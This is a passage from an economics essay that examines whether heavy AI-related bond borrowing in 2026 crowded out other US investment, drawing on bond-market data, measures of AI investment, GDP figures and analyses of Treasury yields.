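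A developer that owns only the building and has borrowed most of its value is much less likely than a hyperscaler to be indifferent to interest rates. The rating agency S&P reported that Hyperion's income would cover its debt payments 1.12 times, a cushion of 12 percent. If Beignet repaid $27 billion in equal yearly installments over 20 years, an extra percentage point of interest would raise each payment by about 8 percent and use up two-thirds of that cushion. A developer facing higher rates has to negotiate a higher rent, put in more of its own money or give up the project. Meta can afford a higher rent, but a weaker tenant might not be able to.

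### What happened when debt became dearer

Bessent called the borrowing "almost yield-agnostic" because, he said, AI companies expect returns so high that they hardly care what interest rate they pay. According to Brown, Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters in September that the companies were "so gung-ho to build these things" that even recent rate increases and high long-term yields would not deter much development. Neither man estimated how much less the companies borrow when yields rise. Bessent also has an interest in the matter, since his department sells bonds that compete with the companies' bonds.

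The record of 2026 broadly fits the two men's view. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about a percentage point between January and October, yet AI-related borrowing more than doubled from the previous year's total. AFP reported that even Meta had to offer more than 7 percent. But this kind of correlation can mislead about crowding out. If companies became more optimistic about AI during the year, they might have borrowed more despite being quite sensitive to interest rates, and they might have borrowed even more at lower yields.

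A brief slowdown in October suggests that AI companies are somewhat sensitive to higher rates. According to 金融界, companies issued $80 billion of AI-related debt in November, so its running total must have been about $519 billion at the end of October. AFP gave a figure of about $500 billion for the first nine months. If the two counts are comparable, companies borrowed about $20 billion in October, compared with an average of more than $50 billion a month before then. That month, the ten-year yield passed 5.3 percent and investors sold the bonds of CoreWeave, a heavily indebted neocloud. However, companies often avoid selling bonds just before they report quarterly results, so October might have been quiet anyway. November was then the second-busiest month of the year, after June, and companies that delay borrowing by a few weeks still reduce the funds available to others.

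The closest case to a project held back by higher rates is a huge Oracle data center in New Mexico, which AFP reported might be delayed. Oracle owes $125 billion and its cash is shrinking every quarter, so expensive debt could well be part of the reason. But AFP did not give a cause, and shortages of power or builders also delay data centers. A researcher named Arun had warned that data-center debt would come due faster than owners could refinance it. By the summer of 2026, according to PREA Quarterly (2026), he thought this danger had receded because companies had begun paying for data centers with bonds, though he still worried that their debts did not match their assets.

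CFi.CN reports that bond investors are meanwhile paying more attention to whether a project will be finished, how well the lease protects them and what collateral they hold. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may determine the pace of AI investment. Matt Brill is one of these lenders, as he runs investment-grade credit in North America for the fund manager Invesco. His argument is compatible with Bessent's, because a company undeterred by higher rates can still run out of lenders.

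## Whether lenders can supply more money

Emmanuel Roman, PIMCO's chief executive, thinks AI companies will eventually ask for more than lenders can provide. At an investment summit in Hong Kong in November 2026, he estimated that the industry would need to raise about $2 trillion a year for five years. According to a Chinese news item, 钛媒体's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元，达到过度水平* (2026), he compared that with a United States bond market of about $12 trillion. He must have meant corporate bonds, because the federal government alone owes far more than $12 trillion. Caixin (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, quotes him as saying that at some point there would be "too much" and something was then "going to break".

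Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, was more confident than Roman, who spoke on the same panel. He expected shareholders to provide more of the money, according to Reuters' *Blackstone president says more tech sector fundraising ahead* (2026). AsiaOne's *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom* (2026) reports that he pointed to share sales by Meta, Google and Oracle and to the stock-market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic. Demand for computing power also reassured him. Companies that Blackstone had invested in were spending 20 times as much on AI models as a year earlier, according to 金融界. He said that telecom companies in the late 1990s had built first and hoped that customers would follow, whereas now the customers were waiting. This demand is a good reason to expect that lenders will be repaid, but it doesn't show that they have enough money to lend.

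Roman's comparison is alarming partly because it measures all the financing that AI might need against one market. 新浪财经 (2026) reported his $10 trillion as debt, while the other two Chinese reports called it financing, which could include shares. If AI companies raised the whole sum in the United States corporate bond market and other companies' debt stayed the same, their new debt would make up $10 trillion of a $22 trillion market after five years, in addition to what they already owe. If they borrowed only 40 percent of the sum, as in Morgan Stanley's forecast, their new debt would be $4 trillion of $16 trillion, or a quarter.

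The smaller figure looks more plausible. According to AsiaOne, S&P expects the six largest American hyperscalers (it counts SpaceX as one) to spend more than $7 trillion on AI between 2025 and 2030. That is about $1.2 trillion a year, and the companies will pay for much of it out of their own cash. But even a quarter of the market would be a lot of debt from one industry, and whether investors would hold it depends on who they are.

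### Who buys corporate bonds

Life insurers and pension funds owe payments to people decades from now, so they like long bonds that pay out at about the same time. Mutual funds buy bonds with savings that their customers can usually withdraw at short notice. Foreign investors also buy American bonds, but they have to either accept the risk that the dollar will fall or pay to protect themselves against it.

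AI companies have partly met a demand for long bonds that other borrowers had left unfilled. Their bonds often run for 20 or 30 years, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. Brill writes that long bonds were fairly scarce at the start of 2026 but no longer are, because technology companies and companies making acquisitions have borrowed heavily. An insurer with enough 30-year bonds may not want more, even if investors who prefer five-year bonds still have plenty of money.

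Many mutual funds track an index, which is a list of bonds weighted by the amount outstanding, and clients judge most other funds against one. When a company sells $25 billion of new bonds, its weight in the index rises and index funds have to buy some of them. Unless savers invest new money, the funds pay for these bonds by holding a little less of everything else. If AI bonds made the index 2 percent larger, a fund would have to cut its other holdings by about 2 percent. AI borrowing could therefore raise other companies' borrowing costs regardless of what fund managers think about AI.

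Fund managers who choose their own bonds might do the same thing deliberately. *Tech issues*, by the British asset manager M&G, warns that they may sell other companies' bonds to buy a hyperscaler's if it offers an attractive new-issue concession, the extra yield on a new bond over the borrower's existing ones. But M&G thinks the volume is not necessarily large enough to crowd out the wider market.

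Limits on how much a fund may lend to one company can make borrowing more expensive for AI companies without leaving other companies worse off, because a fund that has reached its limit for Amazon can't buy more of Amazon's bonds at any price. Most funds probably haven't reached these limits yet, since the five hyperscalers together make up nearly 5 percent of the dollar investment-grade index, or about 1 percent each on average.

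That could change. Damien Hill, who co-manages a bond fund at BNY, estimates that hyperscalers have sold 15 to 20 percent of the year's American investment-grade bonds, Hawker reports for the investment site Trustnet. Hill says the bond market is still much less concentrated than the stock market, but he expects it to catch up if the companies keep borrowing at this rate. He thinks many investors would then want to spread their money more widely.

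Some investors already seem to be treating AI companies differently from other borrowers. In September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that buyers of highly rated bonds were cautious about AI companies but were bidding eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms. John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, told Chief Investment Officer that some bonds from hyperscaler-type companies rated AA or A were trading like bonds rated BBB or BB, while spreads for most other investment-grade companies were historically narrow. If investors had simply run short of money, demand for the banks' bonds should have weakened too.

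### How quickly investors absorb new bonds

Almost every big AI bond sold in the United States by August 2026 lost value as soon as trading began, according to Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg data. Spreads on about two-thirds of new investment-grade bonds normally narrow within a few days of the sale. After Amazon borrowed $25 billion in early July, the spread on the ten-year portion widened by up to 7 basis points. Nvidia's deal of the same size "flew off the shelves", according to GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down*, but its ten-year spread widened by about 5 basis points in the first week.

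These are small movements. An extra 7 basis points on all $25 billion would cost Amazon $17.5 million a year. John Servidea, who helps run investment-grade finance at JPMorgan, thought the market could eventually absorb the bonds but that their size and pace had strained it. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Can the bond market digest AI hyperscaler supply?*, published around the time of a $25 billion Amazon sale, found that investors had absorbed the year's bonds easily. It expected the quantity of net new debt to test the market more than the companies' ability to repay.

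Part of the strain may come from surprise, since investors can set money aside for a large bond if they know it is coming. In *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite*, an October article for Risk.net (Baird-Remba, 2026), credit strategists said that AI companies gave little warning of sales that would go on for years, and that this was straining investors' portfolios. Wallstreetcn reports that banks had begun leaving the largest technology deals out of their weekly forecasts. Mariya Entina, a portfolio manager at DoubleLine, explained that a bank preparing a $20 billion sale would not want to reveal its role or prompt investors to cut their holdings beforehand.

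According to TMTPost, PIMCO found six bond sales in the past year that were larger than investors expected, and each time the company's existing bonds fell unusually far around the announcement. More warning might have spread those losses over a longer period, but investors would still have had to make room in their portfolios for the new bonds.

Borrowers can also attract long-term lenders by paying somewhat more. When BlackRock raised $12.5 billion for a Meta data center, its banks allotted less of the debt to investors who trade quickly and more to pension funds and insurers. BlackRock had to offer a higher premium to attract these long-term buyers, but the spread soon narrowed, unlike the spreads on the earlier deals.

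### Amazon and Alphabet in dollars and euros

The spread on Amazon's bonds may widen because investors are tired of buying them or because they are more worried about Amazon. Torsten Slok of Apollo favored the second explanation in September. The price of credit-default swaps, which insure a lender against default, had risen for hyperscalers but not for banks, and Slok took this as a sign that investors were reassessing the hyperscalers' finances.

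In August, PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui tried to separate these explanations by comparing Amazon's and Alphabet's dollar bonds with their euro bonds (*The AI split between US dollar and euro investment grade*). Because the same company owes the money, the chance of default should be nearly the same in either currency, and worries about the company should widen both spreads. Karoui found that a gap had opened between the two spreads. He thought that differences in the companies' riskiness could hardly explain it and that dollar investors were showing "demand fatigue" relative to euro investors. Hyperscalers make up nearly 5 percent of the dollar index but only 1.2 percent of the euro index, so dollar investors had taken on much more of this debt.

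This is clever evidence, but Slok could still be partly right. Worries about hyperscalers may have widened spreads in both currencies, while fatigue widened the dollar spreads further. Karoui also gave no figure for the gap. Differences in bond maturity or changes in the cost of exchanging euros for dollars could produce a small gap without any fatigue, so a fair comparison has to account for both.

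Even a large gap would show only that Amazon and Alphabet were making their own borrowing more expensive. Karoui's other findings provide a little more evidence about other borrowers. Spreads on the dollar index as a whole were close to their recent lows, and would have been lower without the hyperscalers. But spreads on an unusually large share of dollar bonds had widened by at least 30 basis points more than the index within two months. That share reached its highest level since the American tariff announcements of April 2025 before partly falling back. Companies unconnected to AI may have issued some of those bonds, but Karoui did not say how many.

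### Other sources of money

If buyers of dollar bonds don't want more of a company's debt, it can borrow in another currency, as Amazon and Alphabet have done. By Brill's figures, they sold about $71 billion of bonds in foreign currencies in 2026, roughly 40 percent of their combined total. Hyperscalers have borrowed abroad mostly in euros, but Karoui notes that they have also borrowed in Canada, Britain, Japan and Switzerland. Companies can make this switch quickly. Alphabet told investors in the summer that it would not sell more bonds in the United States that year, and in early November it raised €6 billion.

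How long Europe can help is less clear. In November 2025, Marco Stoeckle of Commerzbank told Advisor Perspectives (2025) that euro investors held too little debt from high-quality American technology companies, so finding buyers should not be the main problem. A year later, Hedgeweek's *AI debt surge threatens European credit markets* described growing pressure on European bond markets from these companies.

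Borrowing abroad may also add less to the US supply of funds than it seems to. If Alphabet raises euros for an American data center, it has to exchange them for dollars, and whoever provides those dollars might otherwise have lent them to somebody else. The country gets extra foreign money only if foreigners increase their purchases of American assets by more than Americans increase their purchases abroad. Krugman, as noted earlier, saw no sign of a surge in foreign money like that of the 1990s.

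Higher yields should attract some of this money, along with money from American savers. Karoui said in June that bond yields were at their highest in 20 years, according to Asia Business Daily's *World's Largest Bond Manager*. Brill also thinks high yields are supporting demand, because many investors care more about the total yield than about the spread over Treasuries. Investors can respond within days by moving money out of other assets, but this may only shift the shortage. If an insurer sells Treasuries to buy Amazon's bonds, for example, someone else must lend to the Treasury in its place.

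Lenders can supply more money to all borrowers only if people save more, which usually happens slowly, if at all. Neither Brill nor Karoui offers evidence of extra saving, and the September Project Syndicate essay argued that saving was declining.

Selling shares, Gray's preferred remedy, takes pressure off the bond market more directly. M&G reports that Oracle, concerned about its balance sheet, used equity to reduce the amount it needed to borrow. A listed company can sell new shares in days, although a first listing takes months. But shares may be hard to sell just when lenders become cautious. At the Hong Kong summit, JPMorgan's Daniel Pinto said that investors expected AI companies' profits to grow too steeply and that a correction was possible. If disappointing profits caused a correction, bond buyers would probably want higher yields too. A pension fund that buys new Oracle shares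 also has less money left for bonds, so share sales ease competition among borrowers without adding to total saving.

Private credit can supply very large sums, though each loan has to be negotiated separately. In late October, Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. The Swiss asset manager Vontobel, in *AI: How deep are the bond market's pockets?*, expects private credit to play a larger role as companies try to avoid repeated enormous bond sales. But private credit funds get much of their money from insurers and pension funds, which are also major buyers of bonds. The two markets overlap in practice. In the financing of Meta's Louisiana data center, PIMCO agreed to help Morgan Stanley sell some of the debt to other investors, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

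Banks may supply more money, because a bank creates a new deposit when it makes a loan and doesn't need to find a saver first. But it needs enough capital to cover possible losses, and the Federal Reserve can discourage lending by raising interest rates if the extra spending pushes up inflation.

### Lenders who are waiting

Some investors are staying out of the AI bond market only for now, because they expect better terms later. Brill says Invesco is "preserving dry powder", or keeping money in reserve, because so much AI investment still needs financing and he expects competition for capital to make bonds cheaper. Queen reasons similarly because, like Bessent, he doubts that AI companies care much about paying another 50 or 100 basis points. If they don't, bonds that are a good deal now will be a better deal later.

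Investors who hold back money until yields rise help push yields up. Other borrowers could suffer if these investors keep the money in cash while they wait, but not if they lend it to a bank or a manufacturer. In either case, the supply of funds for AI is likely to be more elastic over several years than over a few months, because investors have the reserves and intend to invest them.

Fund managers also have a financial interest in what borrowers believe about the supply of money. A company that thinks lenders are scarce will offer them better terms. Roman called the debt for Meta's Louisiana project "incredibly attractive". On the day of his Hong Kong warning about excess, he also said that AI financing deals were attractive and that PIMCO would do more of them. He had earlier told an audience that PIMCO had plenty of money in reserve and would find more to buy if spreads widened, Investment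 Officer reports. Blackstone profits from arranging the financing that Gray defends.

PIMCO and Invesco have mixed interests, because higher yields also reduce the value of the bonds they already own. At the end of November, Brill wrote that investment-grade spreads were still below 80 basis points and that the new debt had not yet affected the broader market. Still, this account is more persuasive because it comes from a lender who is waiting for better terms.

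## Whether AI investment has displaced other investment

The fourth premise of the argument is that other investment has fallen because of AI. Krugman's chart is typical of the evidence. It shows AI investment growing as a share of GDP while all other investment shrinks. The national accounts have no category for AI investment, so an economist drawing such a chart has to decide what to count.

### Counting AI investment

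Government statisticians classify investment by what companies buy, regardless of how they use it. A server counts as a computer whether it trains a language model or runs a payroll. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve Board research note *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimated AI investment by adding up spending on software, data-center buildings, power facilities, and computers and related equipment, then adjusting for imported computers. Most of these categories include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Power facilities, for example, also serve ordinary factories. The researchers left out communications equipment, although data centers contain plenty of it, because that category also covers mobile phones and broadcasting gear.

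Company accounts have similar problems. Amazon usually spends more than any other hyperscaler, but at the end of 2025 servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment. Much of its spending goes on warehouses and delivery. The hyperscalers also lease more and more of their data centers, and their capital expenditure doesn't include what the landlords spent.

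Another estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group. It assumes that without the AI boom, companies' spending on computers would have followed its 2015–2022 trend as a share of GDP, and it counts everything above that trend as AI investment. It then adds data-center construction and its own estimate of networking equipment.

The data published with *The AI Buildout and the Economy* allow a rough version of this calculation. Companies spent about $160 billion on computers and related equipment in 2022, or 0.6 percent of GDP. In the first quarter of 2026 they spent at an annual rate of $384 billion, or 1.2 percent. If the share had stayed at 0.6 percent, they would have spent a little under $200 billion, so the excess is nearly $190 billion. Data-center construction adds $57 billion and networking equipment at least $25 billion, for a total of about $270 billion, slightly less than 1 percent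 of GDP.

Broader definitions of AI investment include whole categories of spending. In the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li calculate that information processing equipment, software and data-center construction made up a third of all business investment in the third quarter of 2025. Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that economists at the St. Louis Fed also include research and development. The broadest of these estimates, in BNP Paribas' *United States* (2025), puts the categories "adjacent" to AI at 9 percent of GDP.

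| What counts as AI investment | Source | Period | Yearly rate | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center construction only | Soto and colleagues | Early 2026 | $57 billion | 0.2% |
| Construction, networking and above-trend computers | Epoch AI's method, roughly applied | Early 2026 | $270 billion | 0.9% |
| Goldman Sachs' estimate of AI investment | Axios | 2026 | $600 billion | 2% |
| All information processing equipment, software and data centers | San Francisco Fed | Third quarter of 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | 4.5% |
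| All "adjacent" categories | BNP Paribas | First half of 2025 | About $2.7 trillion | 9% |

The definition also determines what counts as "other investment". BNP Paribas' categories make up about half of all private fixed investment. If a company cancels an ordinary software project to pay for AI servers, both the cut and the new spending fall within that half, so other investment doesn't change. A narrow definition counts a gas turbine for a data center as other investment, which makes other investment look stronger than it is. Epoch AI acknowledges a further weakness in its method. Companies may be buying fewer ordinary computers to make room for AI, which would make the excess over the trend too small. The method can't detect such a cut, even though it would be a clear case of displacement.

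### Investment in the third quarter of 2026

The latest official figures cover July to September 2026. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts, raised its estimate of annualized GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Investment and consumer spending were both stronger than it first reported. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the stronger business investment to the AI build-out and software. The breakdown below comes from the first estimate, as reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) and *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

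| Type of investment | Real change, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | +37.4% |
| Industrial equipment | +24.7% |
| Software | +9.6% |
| Research and development | +7.5% |
| All business investment | +12.7% |
| Housing | -3.3% |

An annual rate is the change that would result if the quarter's growth continued for a year. Information processing equipment grew by about 8 percent in the quarter itself, and housing investment fell by less than 1 percent. The figures also exclude inflation. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that prices of computers and related equipment, which used to fall, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent. Companies' dollar spending on AI equipment and its share of GDP therefore grew faster than the table suggests.

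Private fixed investment was $5.45 trillion in 2025, nearly 18 percent of GDP, according to DBnomics' *Table 1.5.5. Gross Domestic Product, Expanded Detail* (2026). On the narrow definition, AI made up about half a percentage point of that share and all other investment about 17 points. On BNP Paribas' definition, AI and all other investment were roughly equal.

The growth in industrial equipment investment is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument, which implies that factories should be losing investment. According to BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026), industrial equipment added almost nothing to real GDP growth in the last three quarters of 2025, then 0.05 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.28 in the second. It recovered while AI companies were borrowing more and Treasury yields were rising. But this category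 includes turbines and transformers, which data centers need in large numbers, so part of the recovery may be AI investment.

### Falling shares and falling amounts

McKinsey found that total productive investment stayed flat relative to GDP in the three years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. It also found that investment in data centers tripled over that period and technology investment as a whole grew by half, while many other kinds of investment shrank relative to GDP.

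Crowding out could produce this pattern, but a kind of investment can lose share even while people spend more on it. In these invented figures, in billions of dollars, the total share stays flat as it did in McKinsey's data:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 30,000 | 31,500 |
| AI investment | 450 (1.5%) | 630 (2.0%) |
| Other investment | 3,900 (13.0%) | 3,950 (12.5%) |
| Total investment | 4,350 (14.5%) | 4,580 (14.5%) |

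Companies and households increased their other investment by 50 in the second year, to 3,950, but its share fell by half a percentage point. It would have had to reach 4,095 to keep its 13 percent share. If it would have done so without AI, then the extra 180 of AI spending displaced 145 of other investment, or about 80 cents for each dollar. But if companies and households wanted to spend only 3,950 regardless of AI, it displaced nothing.

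The increase of 50 doesn't show that other investment held up, either. If buildings and machines became 3 percent more expensive, 3,950 would buy only what 3,835 had bought a year earlier, and real investment would have fallen by almost 2 percent. Charts of investment as a share of GDP generally don't distinguish between these possibilities.

Something similar happened in 2025 to an actual category in the national accounts, "other equipment", which includes furniture and farm and construction machinery. BEA's *Private fixed investment* (2026) shows that companies' spending on it rose 4 percent, from an annual rate of $319 billion at the end of 2024 to $333 billion at the end of 2025. GDP in dollars grew slightly faster, so the category's share of GDP fell. After inflation, spending hardly changed over the year, although BEA's *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) shows large quarterly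 swings, including a fall at an annual rate of 10.7 percent in the spring and a rise at an annual rate of 13.5 percent in the summer.

Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, used "other equipment" more broadly, to mean all equipment except computers and communications equipment. According to Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, Pantheon's Oliver Allen found that investment in computers and communications equipment rose at an annual rate of 61 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Investment in other equipment fell at an annual rate of 17 percent, or about 4.5 percent over the quarter, a decline Allen called "worryingly broad-based".

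A 17 percent fall is an actual decline, not just a loss of share, but it may have been more concentrated than Allen suggests. The official "other equipment" class fell at a rate of only 1.9 percent in that quarter, and industrial equipment took just 0.04 percentage points off GDP growth. Most of the fall must therefore have come from the remaining categories, chiefly transportation equipment (cars, trucks and aircraft) and perhaps medical and other instruments. The industrial figure comes from a later revision, so the comparison is approximate. Purchases of aircraft and vehicle fleets are erratic, so one bad quarter for them is weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

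BNP Paribas' evidence covers a longer period. Between the end of 2022 and 2025, investment in data centers grew by 195 percent and in IT equipment by 61 percent, while investment outside the adjacent categories contracted. This is stronger evidence than McKinsey's because spending on the rest fell outright, but it doesn't show what caused the decline.

### Weakness that began before the borrowing

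Companies began borrowing heavily for AI only in the second half of 2025. If their borrowing caused the weakness in other investment, that weakness should have begun at about the same time or later.

Kalyani and Li's study provides the best evidence on timing. They scored American public companies by counting the positive words in sentences about AI in their quarterly earnings calls, subtracting the negative ones, and adjusting for the length of the call. They classified companies with scores well above average as positive about AI, and compared their spending on buildings and equipment with that of the other companies. All of the growth since the first quarter of 2024 came from the AI-positive companies, and most of it came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The other companies' combined investment declined slightly over the same period.

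That is more than a year before the big bond sales, and before AI spending had grown much. In the first quarter of 2024, the companies that Soto and colleagues track, including Oracle and CoreWeave, spent about $48 billion, up from $42 billion at the end of 2022 but far below the $156 billion they spent in the first quarter of 2026. A $6 billion rise in quarterly spending could hardly have held back investment across the rest of corporate America, whether the companies paid for it with cash or debt. Companies that sound enthusiastic about AI may also simply have good prospects, which would have led them to invest more anyway.

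Other kinds of investment weakened somewhat later, but still before the borrowing. Total equipment investment subtracted 0.22 percentage points from growth at the end of 2024, according to BEA. Baker writes that investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Wiseman reports that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters, which means its decline also began in early 2025.

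AI borrowing therefore can't have started the weakness, though it could have prolonged it. A builder who was already struggling in 2025 might have recovered in 2026 if Treasury yields had not risen. Testing this would require knowing how fast housing and factories would have recovered without the AI boom. Axios reports that the Goldman economists estimated the investment lost to higher borrowing costs at perhaps $10 billion.

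### Rates, tariffs, factories and houses

There are at least four other explanations for weak investment outside AI, and some of them predict nearly the same pattern as crowding out.

The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate sharply in 2022 and 2023. Higher rates take time to affect investment, so a slowdown at companies outside AI in early 2024 would fit that timing. However, business investment kept growing while rates were rising. Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* describes this as one of the mysteries of recent economic history and notes that economists attribute the resilience to AI. But computer spending was no higher in 2023 than in 2022, so something else must also have supported investment in those years.

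The end of a boom in factory building probably explains part of the weakness in investment outside AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $52.7 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing and research, and companies responded by building plants. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, writes that technology construction other than data centers has since fallen back as the program ended, while other nonresidential construction has been flat. Because the factory boom peaked as data-center construction took off, total investment outside AI would have looked weak after 2024 even if AI companies had spent nothing.

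Tariffs are harder to distinguish from crowding out. They make imported machinery and steel more expensive, so they should discourage investment in ordinary factories. AI investment should suffer much less, because the Trump administration largely exempted its inputs from the broad tariffs, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Tariffs would therefore produce the pattern Pantheon found, with strong investment in servers and weak investment in most other equipment. They may also have changed when companies bought equipment. BEA recorded growth in investment in information processing equipment at an annual rate of 63 percent in the first quarter of 2025, perhaps because companies hurried to buy before any tariffs took effect. If companies also bought other equipment early, investment in it would have been lower later in the year.

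The strongest case that AI has displaced other investment is in housing, which Krugman's mechanism should hurt most. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, states as a fact that data centers "squeezed out home building" in the third quarter. Wiseman, writing about the same figures on the same day, blames high mortgage rates. Both could be right if AI accounts for much of the mortgage rate, which was 7.32 percent in October. But housing investment was already falling in 2025, and the ten-year Treasury yield was still a percentage point lower in January 2026 than in October. Knightley also points to the surge in house prices after the pandemic, which made homes unaffordable for many buyers. David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management notes that mortgage rates have averaged 7.68 percent over the past 50 years. The current rate is therefore not unusual, but it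 is harder to afford when houses cost more.

Lichtenberg also quotes Kelly as seeing "a silver lining" for markets in the housing slump, because it restrains growth and inflation during the AI boom. In that case, causation partly runs from the housing slump to AI investment. If families are building fewer houses for reasons unrelated to AI, more builders and savings are available for data centers, and AI displaces less other investment than it would in a strong housing market.

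A slowdown in AI spending would be a better test than anything in the data so far. If AI has been holding back investment in housing and factories, that investment should recover as AI spending slows, unless something else changes at the same time. In late October Goldman's economists wrote, "We are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom," but they did not expect such a recovery soon. They forecast that housing investment would fall at a rate of 5 percent in the fourth quarter while business investment, driven by AI, rose by 8.2 percent.

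### Armstrong's reply

In his reply to the Center for Economic and Policy Research, Armstrong based his finding that growth was about as broad as usual on a chart from Capital Economics, a forecasting firm. The chart shows the share of industries whose output was growing after inflation. The share growing faster than GDP also equaled its 20-year average. He then did the same calculation for employment in 13 large sectors and got a similar result.

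He also compared the size of AI's contribution to growth with that of consumer spending, which was nearly three times the contribution of all private investment in the second quarter. His figure of 0.6 percentage points for AI matches the average in Soto and colleagues' data:

| Contribution to annual GDP growth, percentage points | Software | Computers | Data centers and power | Computer trade | Net |
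|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 | -0.01 | 1.01 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.00 | -0.01 | 0.42 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.06 | -0.61 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.06 | -0.45 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.04 | -0.27 | 0.58 |

GDP measures what Americans produce, so an imported server is added as investment and subtracted as an import. Consumers also buy imported computers, and the accounts don't separate these from companies' purchases. Soto and colleagues therefore counted only a fraction of the trade in computers, based on capital goods' share of the country's combined trade in capital and consumer goods. This correction is crude, and it makes a large difference in quarters when companies import heavily.

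Other estimates vary widely. Allen attributed only 0.3 points of the 2.5 percent growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* attributes to AI investment about 1.3 of the roughly 2 points of growth over three quarters. Apollo may count more categories or subtract fewer imports. If Apollo is right, growth is narrower than Armstrong thinks, though his evidence on the number of growing industries doesn't depend on any estimate of AI's contribution.

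None of this is much evidence about displacement, since an industry that cuts investment can keep growing for a while. Suppose an industry has machines worth 1,000, of which 80 wear out each year. If it invests 100, its stock of machines grows by 2 percent. If more expensive loans lead it to invest only 90, the stock still grows by 1 percent, and the industry's output probably keeps growing too. It would appear as a growing industry in the Capital Economics chart even though its investment had fallen by a tenth. To answer the think tank's claim about crowding out, Armstrong would have needed a similar count of industries that were increasing their investment, and an estimate of what they would have invested without AI.

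Imports affect displacement as well as growth, since a server assembled in Taiwan takes no workers away from American factories. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton notes that much of the AI spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on imported goods, and Lichtenberg reports that net trade took 3.3 percentage points off growth. When a country buys more from abroad without selling more, foreigners usually lend it more or buy more of its assets. If imports keep exceeding exports by this much, the surge of foreign money that Krugman looked for and didn't find may still appear, and foreigners would then be financing more of the AI boom than he assumed.

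Armstrong's evidence may even support Krugman's argument a little, because a normal share of industries is growing and unemployment is only slightly above 4 percent, which suggests an economy close to full employment. Armstrong also thinks rising stock prices are encouraging people to spend, and cites a Banque de France model in which this effect explains about 40 percent of the growth in American consumption in 2025. Households that spend their stock-market gains save less of their income, which leaves less for home builders and manufacturers to borrow.

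## Whether AI borrowing has raised Treasury yields

The rate channel matters only if AI borrowing has pushed up Treasury yields. Several banks and bond managers had tried to measure this effect by October, and they disagreed about whether it existed. Blaine Townsend treated it as a fact that month in Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*.

### The path of yields in 2026

The ten-year yield rose from about 4.2 percent in mid-January to 4.38 percent on 8 May, when the 30-year yield was 4.95 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Hyperscalers Now Competing With US Treasury for Capital* (2026). A sell-off later that month took the 30-year yield to its highest level since 2007. The yield fell back, then reached a new peak of 5.337 percent on 18 August, according to Singh's *Dissecting the Latest Surge in Global Bond Yields* (2026).

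The ten-year yield matters more for mortgages and company loans, and it moved later. In the second half of August, PIMCO noted that the yield was still between 3.75 and 4.75 percent, where it had been for several years. By mid-October it was about 5.2 percent. Nearly half of the year's increase, or more, therefore came after mid-August. Most of the research on AI's effect predates the end of that rise.

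Yields also rose abroad. In August, the German ten-year yield was at a 15-year high, the Japanese ten-year yield was at roughly a 30-year high, and the British 30-year yield was close to a 28-year high, according to Singh.

### Three ways to take a yield apart

Economists use models to estimate the two parts of a long yield, expected short-term rates and the term premium, because neither can be observed directly. In June, PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui used one such model in *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* to explain the rise in the ten-year yield since 27 February, the last business day before the war with Iran. The yield had risen by 51 basis points by late May, and he attributed 38 to higher expected short-term rates and 13 to a higher term premium.

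Investors can also compare the yield on an ordinary Treasury with the yield on one whose payments rise with inflation, which is called the real yield. The difference between the two, called breakeven inflation, is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. PIMCO found that the August surge in yields came mostly from real yields, while breakeven inflation stayed fairly stable.

The third comparison is with an interest rate swap, in which two parties exchange interest payments on an imaginary loan for, say, ten years. One pays a fixed rate, called the swap rate, and the other pays whatever the short-term rate turns out to be. Neither lends the other the principal, so the swap rate reflects expected short-term rates and the reward for bearing interest-rate risk, but it doesn't directly reflect the quantity of Treasuries investors have to hold. The swap spread is the gap between the Treasury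 yield and the swap rate.

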